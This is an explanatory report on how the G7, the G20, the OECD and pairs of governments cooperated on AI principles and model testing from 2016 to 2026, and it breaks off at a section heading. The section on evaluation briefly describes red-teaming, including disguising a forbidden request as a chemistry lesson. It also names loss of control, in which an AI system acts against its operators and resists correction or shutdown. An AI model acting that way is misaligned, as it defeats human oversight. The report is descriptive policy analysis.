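# How the G7, the G20 and pairs of governments cooperate on AI risks and on testing AI models, 2016 to 2026

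## What the G7, the G20 and bilateral agreements can do, and what an AI evaluation is

The Group of Seven (G7) and the Group of Twenty (G20) are informal groups of governments whose leaders meet once a year, mainly to discuss the world economy. Since 2016 both groups have also issued texts on artificial intelligence (AI), including principles, a code of conduct for developers, and declarations by leaders and ministers. Pairs of governments have issued such texts too, often as memoranda of understanding. Almost none of these texts is legally binding. Some of them cover the testing of AI models, the trained programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Governments are most concerned with frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, because even the company that builds such a model does not fully know what it can do until somebody tests it.

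### Who sits in the two groups and who sets the agenda

The G7 countries are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union attends every summit but never holds the presidency (Malay Mail, 2026). Six of the countries first met in 1975, after the oil crisis, and Canada joined a year later. Russia belonged from 1998 until 2014, when the others excluded it for annexing Crimea. The French Foreign Ministry says in *France's action in the G7* (2026) that the group has no legal existence, no permanent secretariat and, strictly speaking, no official members.

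The G20 adds twelve countries to those seven: Argentina, Australia, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea and Turkey. The EU is also a member, and the African Union joined in 2023. Finance ministers and central bankers started the group in 1999, and national leaders began meeting in 2008, during the financial crisis. The difference in membership matters a good deal for AI because China, home to several of the leading developers, belongs to the G20 but not the G7.

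The presidency of each group passes to another country every year. France chairs the G7 in 2026, after Italy and Canada, and the United States follows in 2027. The presiding country hosts the meetings, chooses the priorities and decides which outsiders to invite. When the United States took over the G20 on 1 December 2025, it left health off the agenda, as the German Health Ministry noted in *Group of Twenty*. It also declined to invite South Africa, a full member, although other members objected. Whether either group discusses AI risk in a given year, and under what heading, therefore depends heavily on which country presides.

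Most of the work on a summit happens before the leaders arrive. Each leader has a personal envoy, called a sherpa, who negotiates the summit texts over several months. Ministers meet separately on their own subjects, and officials prepare drafts in working groups. France organised its 2026 G7 presidency into seven ministerial tracks, including one for digital matters, with almost 60 working groups beneath them. The G20 has a finance track and a sherpa track, which includes the Digital Economy Working Group, where AI is usually discussed. According to SAIIA, a South African research institute, the leaders adopt a declaration at the end of the year that draws on both tracks. They may shorten or leave out a paragraph on AI that ministers negotiated in the summer.

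The G7 summits of 2025 and 2026 both ended without a final communiqué, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes in *What Does the G7 Do?*, and the leaders issued separate statements on single topics instead. This way, they can still agree on AI when they disagree about Ukraine or trade, but a topic without a willing sponsor can be left without any statement.

Neither the G7 nor the G20 can compel its members to act. They have no treaty, court or inspectors. They decide by consensus, so any one government can block wording it dislikes. A promise takes effect only if the government that made it acts at home. In 2014, G20 leaders adopted a plan to raise their combined output by an extra 2.1 per cent by 2018. They missed the target, and the group could not penalise anyone.

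For the South African G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review* (2025), 20 of the 21 members answered a survey, and 35 per cent of them judged that the G20 had not been effective in carrying out what it had already agreed. These governments were assessing their own work, so the true picture is unlikely to be better. But several members opposed stricter arrangements because, in their view, governments reach consensus in the G20 precisely because nothing they sign there binds them.

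Some summit promises have led to concrete results. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, and the G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009. In both cases, the leaders agreed on a task and left the work to a specialist body. If either group is to do more than recommend AI testing, it will probably do so in the same way.

### Joint statements, chair's statements, declarations and memoranda

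Four kinds of text recur in AI cooperation. They differ in who endorses them and in what one government can do if another breaks a promise.

| Text | Who agrees to it | What follows if a government ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement (or communiqué) | Every member of the meeting | Political embarrassment; the other members can protest |
| Chair's statement | Only the country in the chair answers for it | Nothing, because the other members promised nothing |
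| Declaration | Every government that puts its name to it, whether a whole group or a set of willing states | The same as for a joint statement |
| Memorandum of understanding | The governments or agencies that sign it | The signatories consult; either side can normally withdraw |

A chair's statement usually means that the members could not agree. The G20 foreign ministers met in Atlanta in October 2026 and split over Russia's war in Ukraine, the war against Iran and tariffs, so the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, issued his own summary. It listed priorities such as energy and food security but mentioned no agreements, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *G-20 foreign ministers end Atlanta meeting without consensus on key issues* (2026). A chair's statement can be mistaken for a joint text if the reader overlooks its title. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *G20 Chair’s Statement*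 (2026), from a finance meeting in Asheville, North Carolina, opens with "We, the G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors".

Members who agree on a joint statement may still agree on little else. Alongside the Atlanta meeting, Australia, India, Japan and the United States issued one that used the term "Super Intelligence" six times, each time with an asterisk. According to the footnote, the term means artificial intelligence in Australia, India and Japan. President Trump had ordered the US government to adopt the new name in September 2026, and no other country has done so. In US texts after that date, "Super Intelligence" therefore usually means AI in general, whereas specialists have long used the word for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human.

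Human Rights Watch (2019) argued that declarations matter even though they are not law, because they set out how states ought to behave and influence what states do. The organisation was taking part in talks on a declaration about explosive weapons at the time, so it had a reason to rate declarations highly. Even so, when a government has publicly accepted a standard, its critics can quote it.

Governments draft memoranda of understanding more carefully, because a badly chosen verb could suggest a treaty. In *Australia's practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*, Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade instructs officials to write "will" instead of "shall" and "participants" instead of "parties". Under its model memorandum, the two sides settle disputes by consultation, may not take them to any tribunal, and may leave with six months' written notice. The title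 "memorandum of understanding" is weak evidence that a text is non-binding, because some states also use it for binding texts, as the Council of Europe notes in material on British drafting practice.

A memorandum is attractive because governments can agree on one quickly. The US executive can sign one without the approval of Congress, although it must send Congress the text afterwards if the matter is significant for foreign policy. However, *Information Provided by the United States of America on its Practice* lists things that call for a binding agreement: allocating rights to intellectual property that the partners create together, obliging a partner to pay costs, and giving one country's staff legal immunity in another. Two governments can therefore compare methods and run the same tests under a memorandum, but they would need something closer to a treaty to own a set of tests jointly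 and bind each other to pay for it.

The word "agreement" is itself disputed. In ordinary English it covers all of these texts, and the UN's International Law Commission calls its project on the subject "non-legally binding international agreements". The United States reserves the word for texts with legal force and wants the commission to drop it. In June, the chair of the commission's drafting committee presented five draft conclusions to the commission (Fife, 2026, *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*).

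### How an AI evaluation works

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do.

Suppose a government wants to know how well a model finds security flaws in software. Its testers write 100 short programs and hide one flaw in each. They keep the programs off the internet, because a model that had seen the answers during training would score well from memory. Next they write the model's instructions and decide whether it can run the programs, how long it can work on each and how many attempts it gets. They also set the scoring rule in advance. A task counts as solved if the model produces an input that makes the program fail in the expected way, which a computer can check automatically. Then they run the test and report the percentage of tasks solved.

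Suppose the model always solves 30 of the programs, never solves 50, and solves each of the remaining 20 one time in five. With one attempt per program, it will solve 34 on average, the 30 easy ones plus a fifth of the 20. With ten attempts per program, its chance of solving each of those 20 at least once rises from 20 per cent to about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and its expected score rises to about 48. Anyone who saw only "34 per cent" from one laboratory and "48 per cent" from another would conclude that the second had tested a stronger model, even though the model and the questions were the same.

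Specialists call this part of the work elicitation. It covers the prompts, tools, attempts and computing power that a tester gives a model to bring out its full ability. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. A low score shows only that this tester, with this equipment, did not get the model to succeed, so it is much weaker evidence than a success. Chance also affects scores. If the 100 programs are a sample of all the programs the testers might have written, a score of 34 has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way, so a rival model that scores 40 is not clearly better.

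A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, like the 100 programs. Benchmarks are good for comparing models because testers can give every new model the same tasks. Red-teaming is more open-ended. People act as attackers, sometimes with the help of other AI models, and look for any way to make the model misbehave, for example by disguising a forbidden request as a chemistry lesson. The result is more often a list of weaknesses than a percentage, and two teams testing the same model can produce different lists.

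A pre-deployment test is an evaluation done before the developer releases the model to the public, when the developer can still fix a weakness or hold the model back. Doing either is harder after release, and practically impossible if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained program), because anyone may have a copy.

A tester needs the developer's cooperation for most of this. Anyone can put questions to a released model through its public website, but developers train such models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters. A tester who gets only refusals learns something about these safeguards but very little about what the model could do without them, so measuring that ability requires a version with the safeguards switched off. A thorough test may also require the model's intermediate reasoning, technical information about how the developer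 built it, and permission to make many thousands of requests. Testers will usually find more in a month than in two days. For a pre-deployment test, the developer has to provide access to the unreleased model early enough for people to act on the findings.

A few dangers come up most often in the texts on AI safety. A model could find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them, which would let people who lack the skill today carry out serious cyberattacks. It could also guide someone without specialist training through making a chemical or biological weapon. Another danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people who run it and they cannot correct it or shut it down.

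### Why a government would want another country's result

A developer in California can offer a new model to users in Paris, Nairobi and Tokyo on the same day. Users in each place face its risks, but their governments do not automatically gain the means to test it. Few people know how to run a demanding evaluation, and those who do can usually earn more at the companies they would be testing. Some governments have set up national institutes to test AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but most countries have nothing comparable. Several of the institutes have worked together since 2024 in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

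Secrecy and unequal access to models widen the gap between governments in their ability to test AI. A tester needs classified knowledge to judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work, and a country without that knowledge cannot write the questions or mark the answers. A company also has more reason to open an unreleased model to a government that can regulate it or buy from it than to one that can do neither. A government without its own testing institute often has to rely on another country's results or the developer's own account.

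To use a foreign result safely, the receiving government would have to know which tasks the testers set, how many attempts they allowed and whether the safeguards were on. Without this information, it could not tell a result of 34 from one of 48. In tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks, these are often the details that the testing country has the strongest reasons to keep secret.

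## 2016 to 2020: the first shared principles and the US–UK declaration on AI research

Governments began negotiating about AI several years before any of them had an institute for testing models. Between 2016 and 2020 they agreed on general principles for developers and set up an international body of experts. The United States and the United Kingdom also promised to do more AI research together. These agreements deal mostly with economic growth, privacy and skills.

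### The G7 from Takamatsu to Charlevoix

Japan put AI on the G7's agenda in April 2016, when it hosted the group's ministers responsible for information and communication technology (ICT) in Takamatsu for their first meeting in 21 years. Japan's communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, brought a one-page handout from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, titled *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*. It listed eight principles for researchers: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Controllability meant that humans could control a networked AI system, and safety meant that the system would not endanger anyone's life or body.

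The G7 ministers did not adopt the eight principles. Their joint declaration (G7, 2016) mentions AI once, in paragraph 27 of 34, alongside the internet of things, big data, 5G and robotics. The ministers promised to encourage research on such technologies and to take their wider effects on society into account.

Accounts differ on how far the other countries accepted Japan's idea. The official summary, *Outcomes of the G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2016), uses "we agreed" for several other topics but only "Japan proposed" for AI. Takaichi told reporters that the others had generally supported her call for further discussion (The Japan Times, 2016). Tsuchiya, an official from her ministry, wrote in *Towards AI Network Society* (2018) that the participating countries had agreed to the proposal. All three accounts can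 be true if the ministers agreed only to discuss the idea further.

Takaichi said in the *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa, Joint Press Conference* (2016) that she wanted the G7 to write principles with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD is a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that studies public policy and sets standards for its members. Governments did eventually work through the OECD. In the meantime, Japanese experts expanded the handout into draft guidelines with nine principles. In September 2017, the G7 ministers met again in Turin and endorsed "human-centric" AI. Innovation ministers of the G7 (2018) built on this in Montreal the following March.

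In June 2018, at Charlevoix in Quebec, the G7 leaders issued eight declarations on one day, including the *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which contains twelve commitments. They promised to support research, retrain workers, protect privacy, help small companies use AI, and encourage voluntary codes of conduct for digital security. Six of the twelve mention women or gender equality, a priority of the Canadian hosts.

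The leaders used the word "commit" at the top of the list, but the verbs below it are milder: "endeavour to promote", "support", "facilitate", "encourage". The leaders set no deadlines and named no sums of money. A government could have kept most of these promises by continuing its existing programmes.

### The OECD principles of May 2019

In May 2018 the OECD's committee on the digital economy agreed to set up an expert group. The group brought together more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, who met four times in Paris, Massachusetts and Dubai between September 2018 and February 2019. Governments turned the group's work into the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which ministers adopted on 22 May 2019. The OECD describes it as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The Japan Times (2019) reported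 that the OECD's 36 members and six other countries had adopted it by June.

The text has two halves. Five principles apply to everyone involved with AI, and five recommendations apply to governments.

| Heading in 2019 | What the OECD asks for |
|---|---|
| **Principles** | |
| 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Use AI to benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality |
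| 1.2 Human-centred values and fairness | Respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with safeguards such as leaving room for a human to decide |
| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | Tell people when they are dealing with AI, and let those whom it harms challenge the outcome |
| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | Make systems work properly in normal use and foreseeable misuse, keep records, and manage risks throughout |
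| 1.5 Accountability | Answer for the system's proper functioning and for respecting the other principles |
| **Recommendations to governments** | |
| 2.1 Investing in AI research and development | Consider long-term public funding for research and open datasets, and encourage private investment |
| 2.2 Fostering a digital ecosystem for AI | Promote access to technology and infrastructure, and safe ways to share data |
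| 2.3 Shaping an enabling policy environment for AI | Help systems move from research into use, and review existing rules |
| 2.4 Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation | Train people and support workers who lose their jobs |
| 2.5 International co-operation for trustworthy AI | Share knowledge, and promote global technical standards and comparable statistics |

Most of the principles are addressed to "AI actors", by which the OECD means anyone who plays an active part in building or running an AI system. The phrases "appropriate to the context" and "consistent with the state of art" qualify several times what these actors should do. These qualifiers let the same principles cover both a medical scanner and a music app, but they also make it hard to prove that anyone has broken a principle.

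An OECD recommendation, unlike an OECD decision, is not legally binding. Members are still expected to do their utmost to carry it out, and those that do not intend to usually abstain when the others adopt it. The OECD also follows up on its recommendations, whereas the G7 has no staff for such follow-up. In this case, an OECD committee had to report on progress within five years.

The OECD (2024) noted that only a few countries had national AI strategies in 2017. By early 2024, 41 of the 46 countries that had signed up to its AI principles had one. This is weak evidence that the principles had an effect, because AI was advancing quickly and many governments would have written a strategy anyway. It is also weak because governments reported their own policies and the OECD was assessing its own principles.

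The OECD's definition of an "AI system" is better evidence of influence. The OECD revised it in November 2023, and the EU adopted the revised version in its AI Act, as did the Council of Europe in its convention on AI. The AI Act is binding law and the convention binds the states that ratify it, so wording from a non-binding text has helped determine which systems some binding rules cover.

### What China and Russia accepted in the G20

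Japan used its 2019 G20 presidency to take the OECD's work to a wider group. On 8 and 9 June, less than three weeks after the OECD vote, trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba. AI had never been on the agenda of G20 talks before. All members took part, according to the ministers' joint statement (G20, 2019), so China and Russia were among the governments that agreed to it.

The ministers attached an annex called the "G20 AI Principles". It follows the OECD text closely, with the same division into principles and recommendations and the same opening words in the first principle. The main difference is in the opening verbs. The OECD recommends that governments "promote and implement" the principles and "implement" the recommendations. In the annex, the G20 only "supports" the principles and "takes note of" the recommendations. In diplomatic usage, taking note of something means acknowledging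 it without endorsing it.

At their summit in Osaka later that month, the G20 leaders committed to a "human-centered approach to AI". They welcomed the principles, which they described as non-binding.

For most G20 countries the weaker verbs made little difference. Thirteen of the 19 belonged to the OECD or had signed its text separately, so they had already accepted the stronger version. The other six (China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa) were not on the OECD's list of signatories in December 2023.

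China and Russia therefore publicly supported principles under which AI developers and operators should respect human rights, the rule of law and democratic values. But neither government promised to pass a law, follow the five policy recommendations, take part in the OECD's monitoring or let anyone inspect or test an AI system. The Chinese and US governments understand "democratic values" very differently, and the principles do not define the term. This vagueness probably made it easier for both to agree.

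The wording became slightly stronger in 2020, when G20 digital ministers each committed to advance the principles "in accordance with national priorities" (Eye of Riyadh, *G20 digital economy ministers agree to realize digital technologies*). That phrase lets each government decide how much to do. G20 leaders were still reaffirming the principles in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit*, 2025).

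### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France wanted a permanent body as well as principles. The *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Global Affairs Canada, 2018), issued in June 2018, committed the two countries to promoting AI "grounded in human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation and economic growth". That December they announced plans for an International Panel on AI, which became the Global Partnership on AI.

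The G7 countries launched the partnership in May 2020, according to FedScoop's *US, UK enter new AI research agreement promoting 'democratic values'*. G7 science ministers backed it that month, though the formal launch followed on 15 June. The fourteen countries that founded it with the EU included the G7 members, India, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea, but not China or Russia. The White House described its purpose as "multi-stakeholder cooperation in the advancement of AI that reflects democratic values", in a passage quoted in insideHPC's *U.S. Announces AI R&D Agreement with UK*. Experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society studied policy questions together, but they had no power to regulate developers.

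The partnership overlapped with the OECD from the beginning. The OECD had launched its own network of AI experts a few months earlier, in February 2020, and it also hosted the partnership's secretariat. In July 2024 the members merged the partnership with the OECD's work on AI and kept the partnership's name for the combined body.

### The US–UK declaration of September 2020

On 25 September 2020 the United States and the United Kingdom signed a declaration on AI research. US chief technology officer Michael Kratsios signed for the United States, and cabinet ministers Oliver Dowden and Alok Sharma signed for the United Kingdom. The White House (2020) called it a "historic agreement". The *Declaration of the United States of America and the United Kingdom*, as published by the UK government (2020), has seven opening clauses, four planned activities and a plan for regular talks.

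In the opening clauses, the two governments give their reasons for cooperating, starting with the importance of AI for economic growth, health, democratic values and national security, and their wish to use it to improve people's lives. In the third clause, they recognise the value of "shared best practice on public data sets" and of exchanging information about their rules to remove barriers to innovation while keeping public confidence.

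The US and UK governments could satisfy the clause by comparing how they publish data and telling each other about new rules. They named no dataset and did not promise to make their rules more alike. FedScoop described the clause more broadly, reporting that the two countries would explore a system in which they shared datasets and regulatory frameworks.

The remaining opening clauses cover early-stage research, public trust, the workforce and public-private partnerships. The workforce clause mentions apprenticeships, reskilling and computer science education. The governments expect partnerships with companies to help turn research into products. These clauses all begin with "recognizing", so they describe what the governments consider important but do not oblige either government to fund programs such as apprenticeships.

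The governments then list four things that they "intend" to do, building on a science and technology agreement that they signed in 2017:

1. They will review and use the cooperation that already exists. Their example is a memorandum between the US National Science Foundation and UK Research and Innovation, two large public funders of research.
2. They will recommend priorities for future work in fields where both have a strong interest, such as interdisciplinary research and "intelligent systems".
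3. They will coordinate the planning of research "as appropriate", including joint work by researchers and students and partnerships with companies.
4. They will promote research on "challenging technical issues" and protect against the use of AI for authoritarianism and repression.

The US announcement, as insideHPC reported it, gives explainability and fairness as examples of those technical issues, while the text on the British government's website gives none. FedScoop interpreted the declaration as part of a US effort to contrast its use of AI with China's, an interpretation that fits the last item on the list.

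Finally, the two governments say they intend to set up a "Government-to-Government dialogue" on these subjects. They do not specify who would lead it, how often it would meet or when it would start.

Projects are difficult to trace to the declaration because the governments gave it no budget, named no projects and required no progress reports. Even a joint AI project that the two research funders paid for after 2020 would be weak evidence of the declaration's influence, since they could have funded it under their earlier memorandum. A call for proposals or a record of the dialogue that cited the declaration would be much better evidence.

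Later cooperation had a different basis. Science advisers to the US president and the British prime minister met in March 2024 to discuss AI and other technologies. The *PCAST CST Joint Statement* traces the meeting to a 2021 request by the two countries' leaders, and some of the topics discussed to a 2023 declaration.

The UK government's publication page and a White House list of international AI texts both date the US–UK declaration on AI research to 25 September 2020. People sometimes date it to 2023, probably because the two countries issued *The Atlantic Declaration* (White House, 2023) in June of that year. That is a different and broader text, which also covers semiconductors, quantum technology, telecommunications and synthetic biology.

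### How little these texts contain about testing

The OECD text of 2019 comes closest to the subject of testing, in two places. One is recommendation 2.3, under which governments should consider "experimentation" as a way to provide a controlled environment where AI systems "can be tested, and scaled-up". Regulators call this a sandbox, where a company tries out a new product under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Sandboxes are meant to help products reach the market. The OECD did not suggest that a system should have to pass a test before release, or that a government should run one.

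The other place is the definition of an AI system's lifecycle, where "verification and validation" comes between building a system and deploying it. In engineering, verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does the job it is meant to do. Recommendation 2.5 calls for internationally comparable metrics, but they are meant to track AI research, development and deployment rather than measure what a particular model can do.

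Even the sandbox had less support in the G20 than the principles, because it was among the recommendations that members only took note of.

At Charlevoix, the G7 leaders promised to promote research by industry in "safety, assurance, data quality, and data security". Assurance means giving others good reason to trust a system, for example by testing it. The leaders did not plan any tests by governments.

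Both G7 texts also touch on access to the inside of a system, which some testers would later want. At Takamatsu, ministers opposed general rules that make companies hand over the source code of mass-market software before they can sell it, but accepted that governments have a legitimate interest in assessing the security of such products. The Charlevoix leaders listed source code disclosure among discriminatory trade practices, without acknowledging that interest. Both positions show that the G7 treated access mainly as a trade problem at the time, but they do not prevent governments from testing AI, since testers can learn a great deal without source code.

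The US–UK declaration does not mention testing or evaluation at all.

One reason for these gaps is the kind of AI that officials had in mind. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives set by people. A bank's credit-scoring program fits this definition well. The bank knows what the program is for and can check its predictions by seeing which customers repay their loans. A general-purpose chatbot has no single task that its developer could check in this way.

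In November 2023, the OECD added "content" to the list of outputs in its definition of an AI system to make clear that the definition covers generative AI. In May 2024, it expanded the checking phase of the lifecycle to "test, evaluate, verify and validate" and added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The revised text does not specify who should carry out the tests or when one government should accept another's results.

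## 2021 to 2023: the Atlantic Declaration, the US–EU roadmap and attempts to match national frameworks

Between 2021 and 2023, the United States signed a declaration with the UK that was much broader than their 2020 one, planned joint work on evaluation with the European Union, and began matching its AI framework to those of other countries. Officials spent much of this time comparing terminology and procedures, and ran few, if any, joint tests.

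### The Atlantic Declaration of June 2023

President Joe Biden and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the Atlantic Declaration, which is mainly about economic security, on 8 June 2023. The text published by the White House has five parts, on new technologies, the protection of technology and supply chains, digital policy, clean energy, and defence, health and space. The two governments planned to negotiate over minerals for car batteries, coordinate their export controls and cooperate on civil nuclear power. The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Atlantic Declaration for a Twenty-First Century US-UK Economic Partnership* notes that they did not conclude a trade agreement.

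The part on new technologies has one line on AI, and the part on digital policy has a paragraph. In both, the governments promise to work together more quickly on AI and to focus on developing it safely and responsibly. In the longer passage, they also welcome the work of the OECD, the UN, the G7 and others, and the United States makes its only specific commitment on AI, which is to attend "at a high level" the AI safety summit that Sunak was planning for later that year.

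The governments expected the summit to deal with, among other things, "safety measures to evaluate and monitor risks from AI". Their 2020 declaration had no such phrase. Neither government promised to test a model or share results.

Two other items had some bearing on AI. One was a "data bridge" that lets companies send personal data between the two countries under agreed privacy protections. The other was joint work on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse data or train a model without exposing the individuals in the data.

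The two governments carried out several of these plans. The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and Vice President Kamala Harris attended. Senior officials reviewed progress in May 2024 and listed the launch of the data bridge and a memorandum of understanding on AI safety among the results (White House, 2024). The joint work on privacy-enhancing technologies is harder to trace.

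The memorandum matters most for testing, but the Declaration was only partly responsible for it. The Declaration contains no plan for a memorandum, and neither country had a national AI institute in June 2023. Both announced one around the time of the Bletchley summit, so the summit probably did more to bring the memorandum about.

Other follow-up was less specific. After the science advisers' meeting of March 2024, PCAST and CST, the two governments' advisory councils, encouraged more joint AI research and safe access to data but did not recommend joint testing. BritishAmerican Business, a transatlantic business group, called the Declaration an "ambitious list of aspirations" in *An Opportunity Not to be Missed* (2024).

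### The US–EU roadmap of December 2022

The United States and the EU set up a Trade and Technology Council in 2021. Ministers met about once or twice a year, and officials worked in groups between meetings. The Biden administration wanted to repair relations after disputes over steel and aluminium tariffs, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The Future of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council* (2025).

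The EU was negotiating a binding law, the AI Act, while the United States was relying on voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that works on measurement and technical standards. A company with customers in both markets might have to describe the same risk twice, in different terms.

The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) is dated 1 December, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It acknowledged that the EU and the United States might disagree about who should assess risks and how much of this assessment the law should require. It set out three areas of work that did not depend on settling the disagreement.

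| Area | What the two sides planned | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | Compare the terms in each side's main documents and develop a shared understanding of them | Two published lists, in May 2023 and April 2024 |
| Standards and tools | Find international standards of interest to both, and build a public collection of metrics and methods | By May 2023, a survey of each side's part in international standards work; no known public collection |
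| Monitoring risks | Track known and new risks, partly from reports of incidents, and create benchmarks and evaluations | No known tracker or joint tests |

The third area came closer to AI testing than anything in the G7 and G20 texts of 2016 to 2020. The officials wanted "interoperable tests and evaluations", meaning tests whose results both sides could use. They recognised that an accuracy score does not show whether a system is fit for use, because the harm from a mistake depends on where people use the system. They also recognised that large models were developing abilities nobody had designed into them, which made it hard to know what to test for.

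The roadmap gave nobody the power to overcome these difficulties. Officials who presented it to outside groups stressed that each side would keep "full autonomy" and that the council "will not produce standards", according to the European Commission's *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI* (2023). Jeanmaire (2023), in *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*, welcomed the plan for practical results such as the shared collection of metrics, but thought the council's non-binding nature would limit its impact.

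### What the terminology lists contain

At their meeting in May 2023, ministers launched an expert group for each area, according to the announcement in AmCham Norway's *Input on the first edition of TTC WG1 EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy*. They also released a first list of 65 terms, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. For each term, the experts looked for EU and US definitions, compared them, and wrote or chose a final version.

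The entry for "reliability" shows why this was worth doing. In the EU definition, a system is reliable if it behaves as expected, even with new inputs. The US column uses an OECD definition, in which reliability means how close a first estimate is to later estimates of the same thing. Two laboratories could both report that a model was "reliable" after measuring different properties. The experts chose the EU definition.

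The experts found only US definitions of "test" and "evaluation", and adopted them. A test is a technical operation that determines a product's characteristics or performance "according to a specified procedure". An evaluation determines how far something "meets its specified criteria". These definitions are sensible, but they don't specify the procedure or the criteria, which two governments would need to agree on before they could compare results.

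The experts set aside another 41 terms as "pending", mostly because lawmakers were still defining them. These include "artificial intelligence", "foundation models", "incident", "documentation", "risk" and "harm". The roadmap had named risk and harm among the key terms that needed compatible definitions. The experts were also unsure where some terms belonged. "Validation", for example, is defined in the main list but also appears among the pending terms.

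The experts had a good reason to leave legal terms alone. *The consumer perspective on the joint EU-US roadmap on AI* (2023) warned that officials could pre-empt elected lawmakers by fixing definitions first. Too narrow a definition of "bias", for instance, might not cover every kind of discrimination that the EU addresses. The experts did define AI bias, but broadly, as repeatable errors that produce unfair outcomes and can arise at many stages of a system's development.

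Ministers released a second edition of the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* at their sixth meeting, in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024. After receiving 34 outside contributions, the experts had amended 24 terms and added 13. Four of the additions came from the pending group: AI system, deep fake, training data and the lifecycle of an AI system. Risk and harm were not among them. For AI system, the experts used the OECD's definition.

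Nobody had commented on 24 of the original 65 terms, which the experts took as evidence of an emerging consensus. This is weak evidence, because people may have had no objection to a definition such as that of "structured data", or they may not have thought it important enough to comment on.

At their meeting in Leuven, the ministers also announced a new research alliance, according to Nextgov's *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance* (2024). That was the last ministerial meeting before Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025.

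European officials had expected this problem. Minutes obtained by Euronews (2024) just after the US election indicate that the working group on technical standards would continue, but the political will to keep the council going "remains to be seen". Five EU countries, including Austria and Poland, were worried about future cooperation on digital standards. In March 2025 PISM, a Polish research institute, expected the council to lose importance, in *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (2025). Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, was already calling the council "now-dormant" in *Lessons from the TTC for Europe's Foreign Economic Policy*, and saw no credible sign that the United States wanted a meaningful partnership with the EU.

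The terminology lists are still usable without the council because anyone can copy a definition. The shared collection of metrics and the risk tracker would have needed staff to keep adding to them, so they depended much more on continued political support.

### How a crosswalk works

A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one country's AI framework to those of another without changing either framework. The United States and Singapore published one in October 2023, the first that either had completed with another government, according to MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*.

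The US side of the table is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in January 2023. It has four functions. "Govern" covers an organisation's policies and responsibilities, "Map" covers the setting where it will use a system, "Measure" covers testing and monitoring, and "Manage" covers how it responds to the risks it finds. The functions divide into 19 categories, such as Measure 2, and then into more detailed items.

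Singapore's AI Verify consists of a software toolkit and a testing framework based on 11 principles, including safety, fairness and accountability. Companies use the toolkit to run technical tests on their models and to record their answers to questions about their procedures. In 2023 it was suitable for models that classify things or predict numbers, but not for generative AI such as chatbots.

Suppose a bank wants to use a model in both countries to predict which loan applicants will repay, and needs to document its test results:

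1. It starts with item 2.1 under "Measure" in the NIST framework. This asks for a record of the test data, the metrics and the testing tools.
2. The crosswalk matches whole categories rather than single items, so the bank looks up Measure 2, on evaluating AI systems for "trustworthy characteristics".
3. In that row, NIST (2023) lists the numbers of AI Verify processes under all 11 principles. The natural place to begin is reproducibility, the principle that the company or an outsider should be able to replicate the system's output. The row gives processes 3.11 and 3.14 under that heading.
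4. The bank completes these checks in the AI Verify toolkit, runs the technical tests and saves the results.
5. It keeps the same file as evidence for Measure 2. Process 3.14 appears, in whole or in part, in six other rows of the table, so the bank may be able to use the file there as well.

The crosswalk means the bank's staff don't have to read both frameworks and decide for themselves where the two overlap. It lets a company use AI Verify to pursue the goals of both, and the AI Verify Foundation, which oversees the toolkit, expects this to reduce the cost of meeting several sets of requirements. Both frameworks are voluntary, so the saving matters mainly to companies whose customers or regulators expect them to follow both.

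The bank still has to use its judgement, because many processes match several categories and Measure 2 alone matches dozens of processes. NIST also warns in its *Crosswalk Documents* that listing a crosswalk does not mean either framework fully covers the other.

### Why matching entries do not make results comparable

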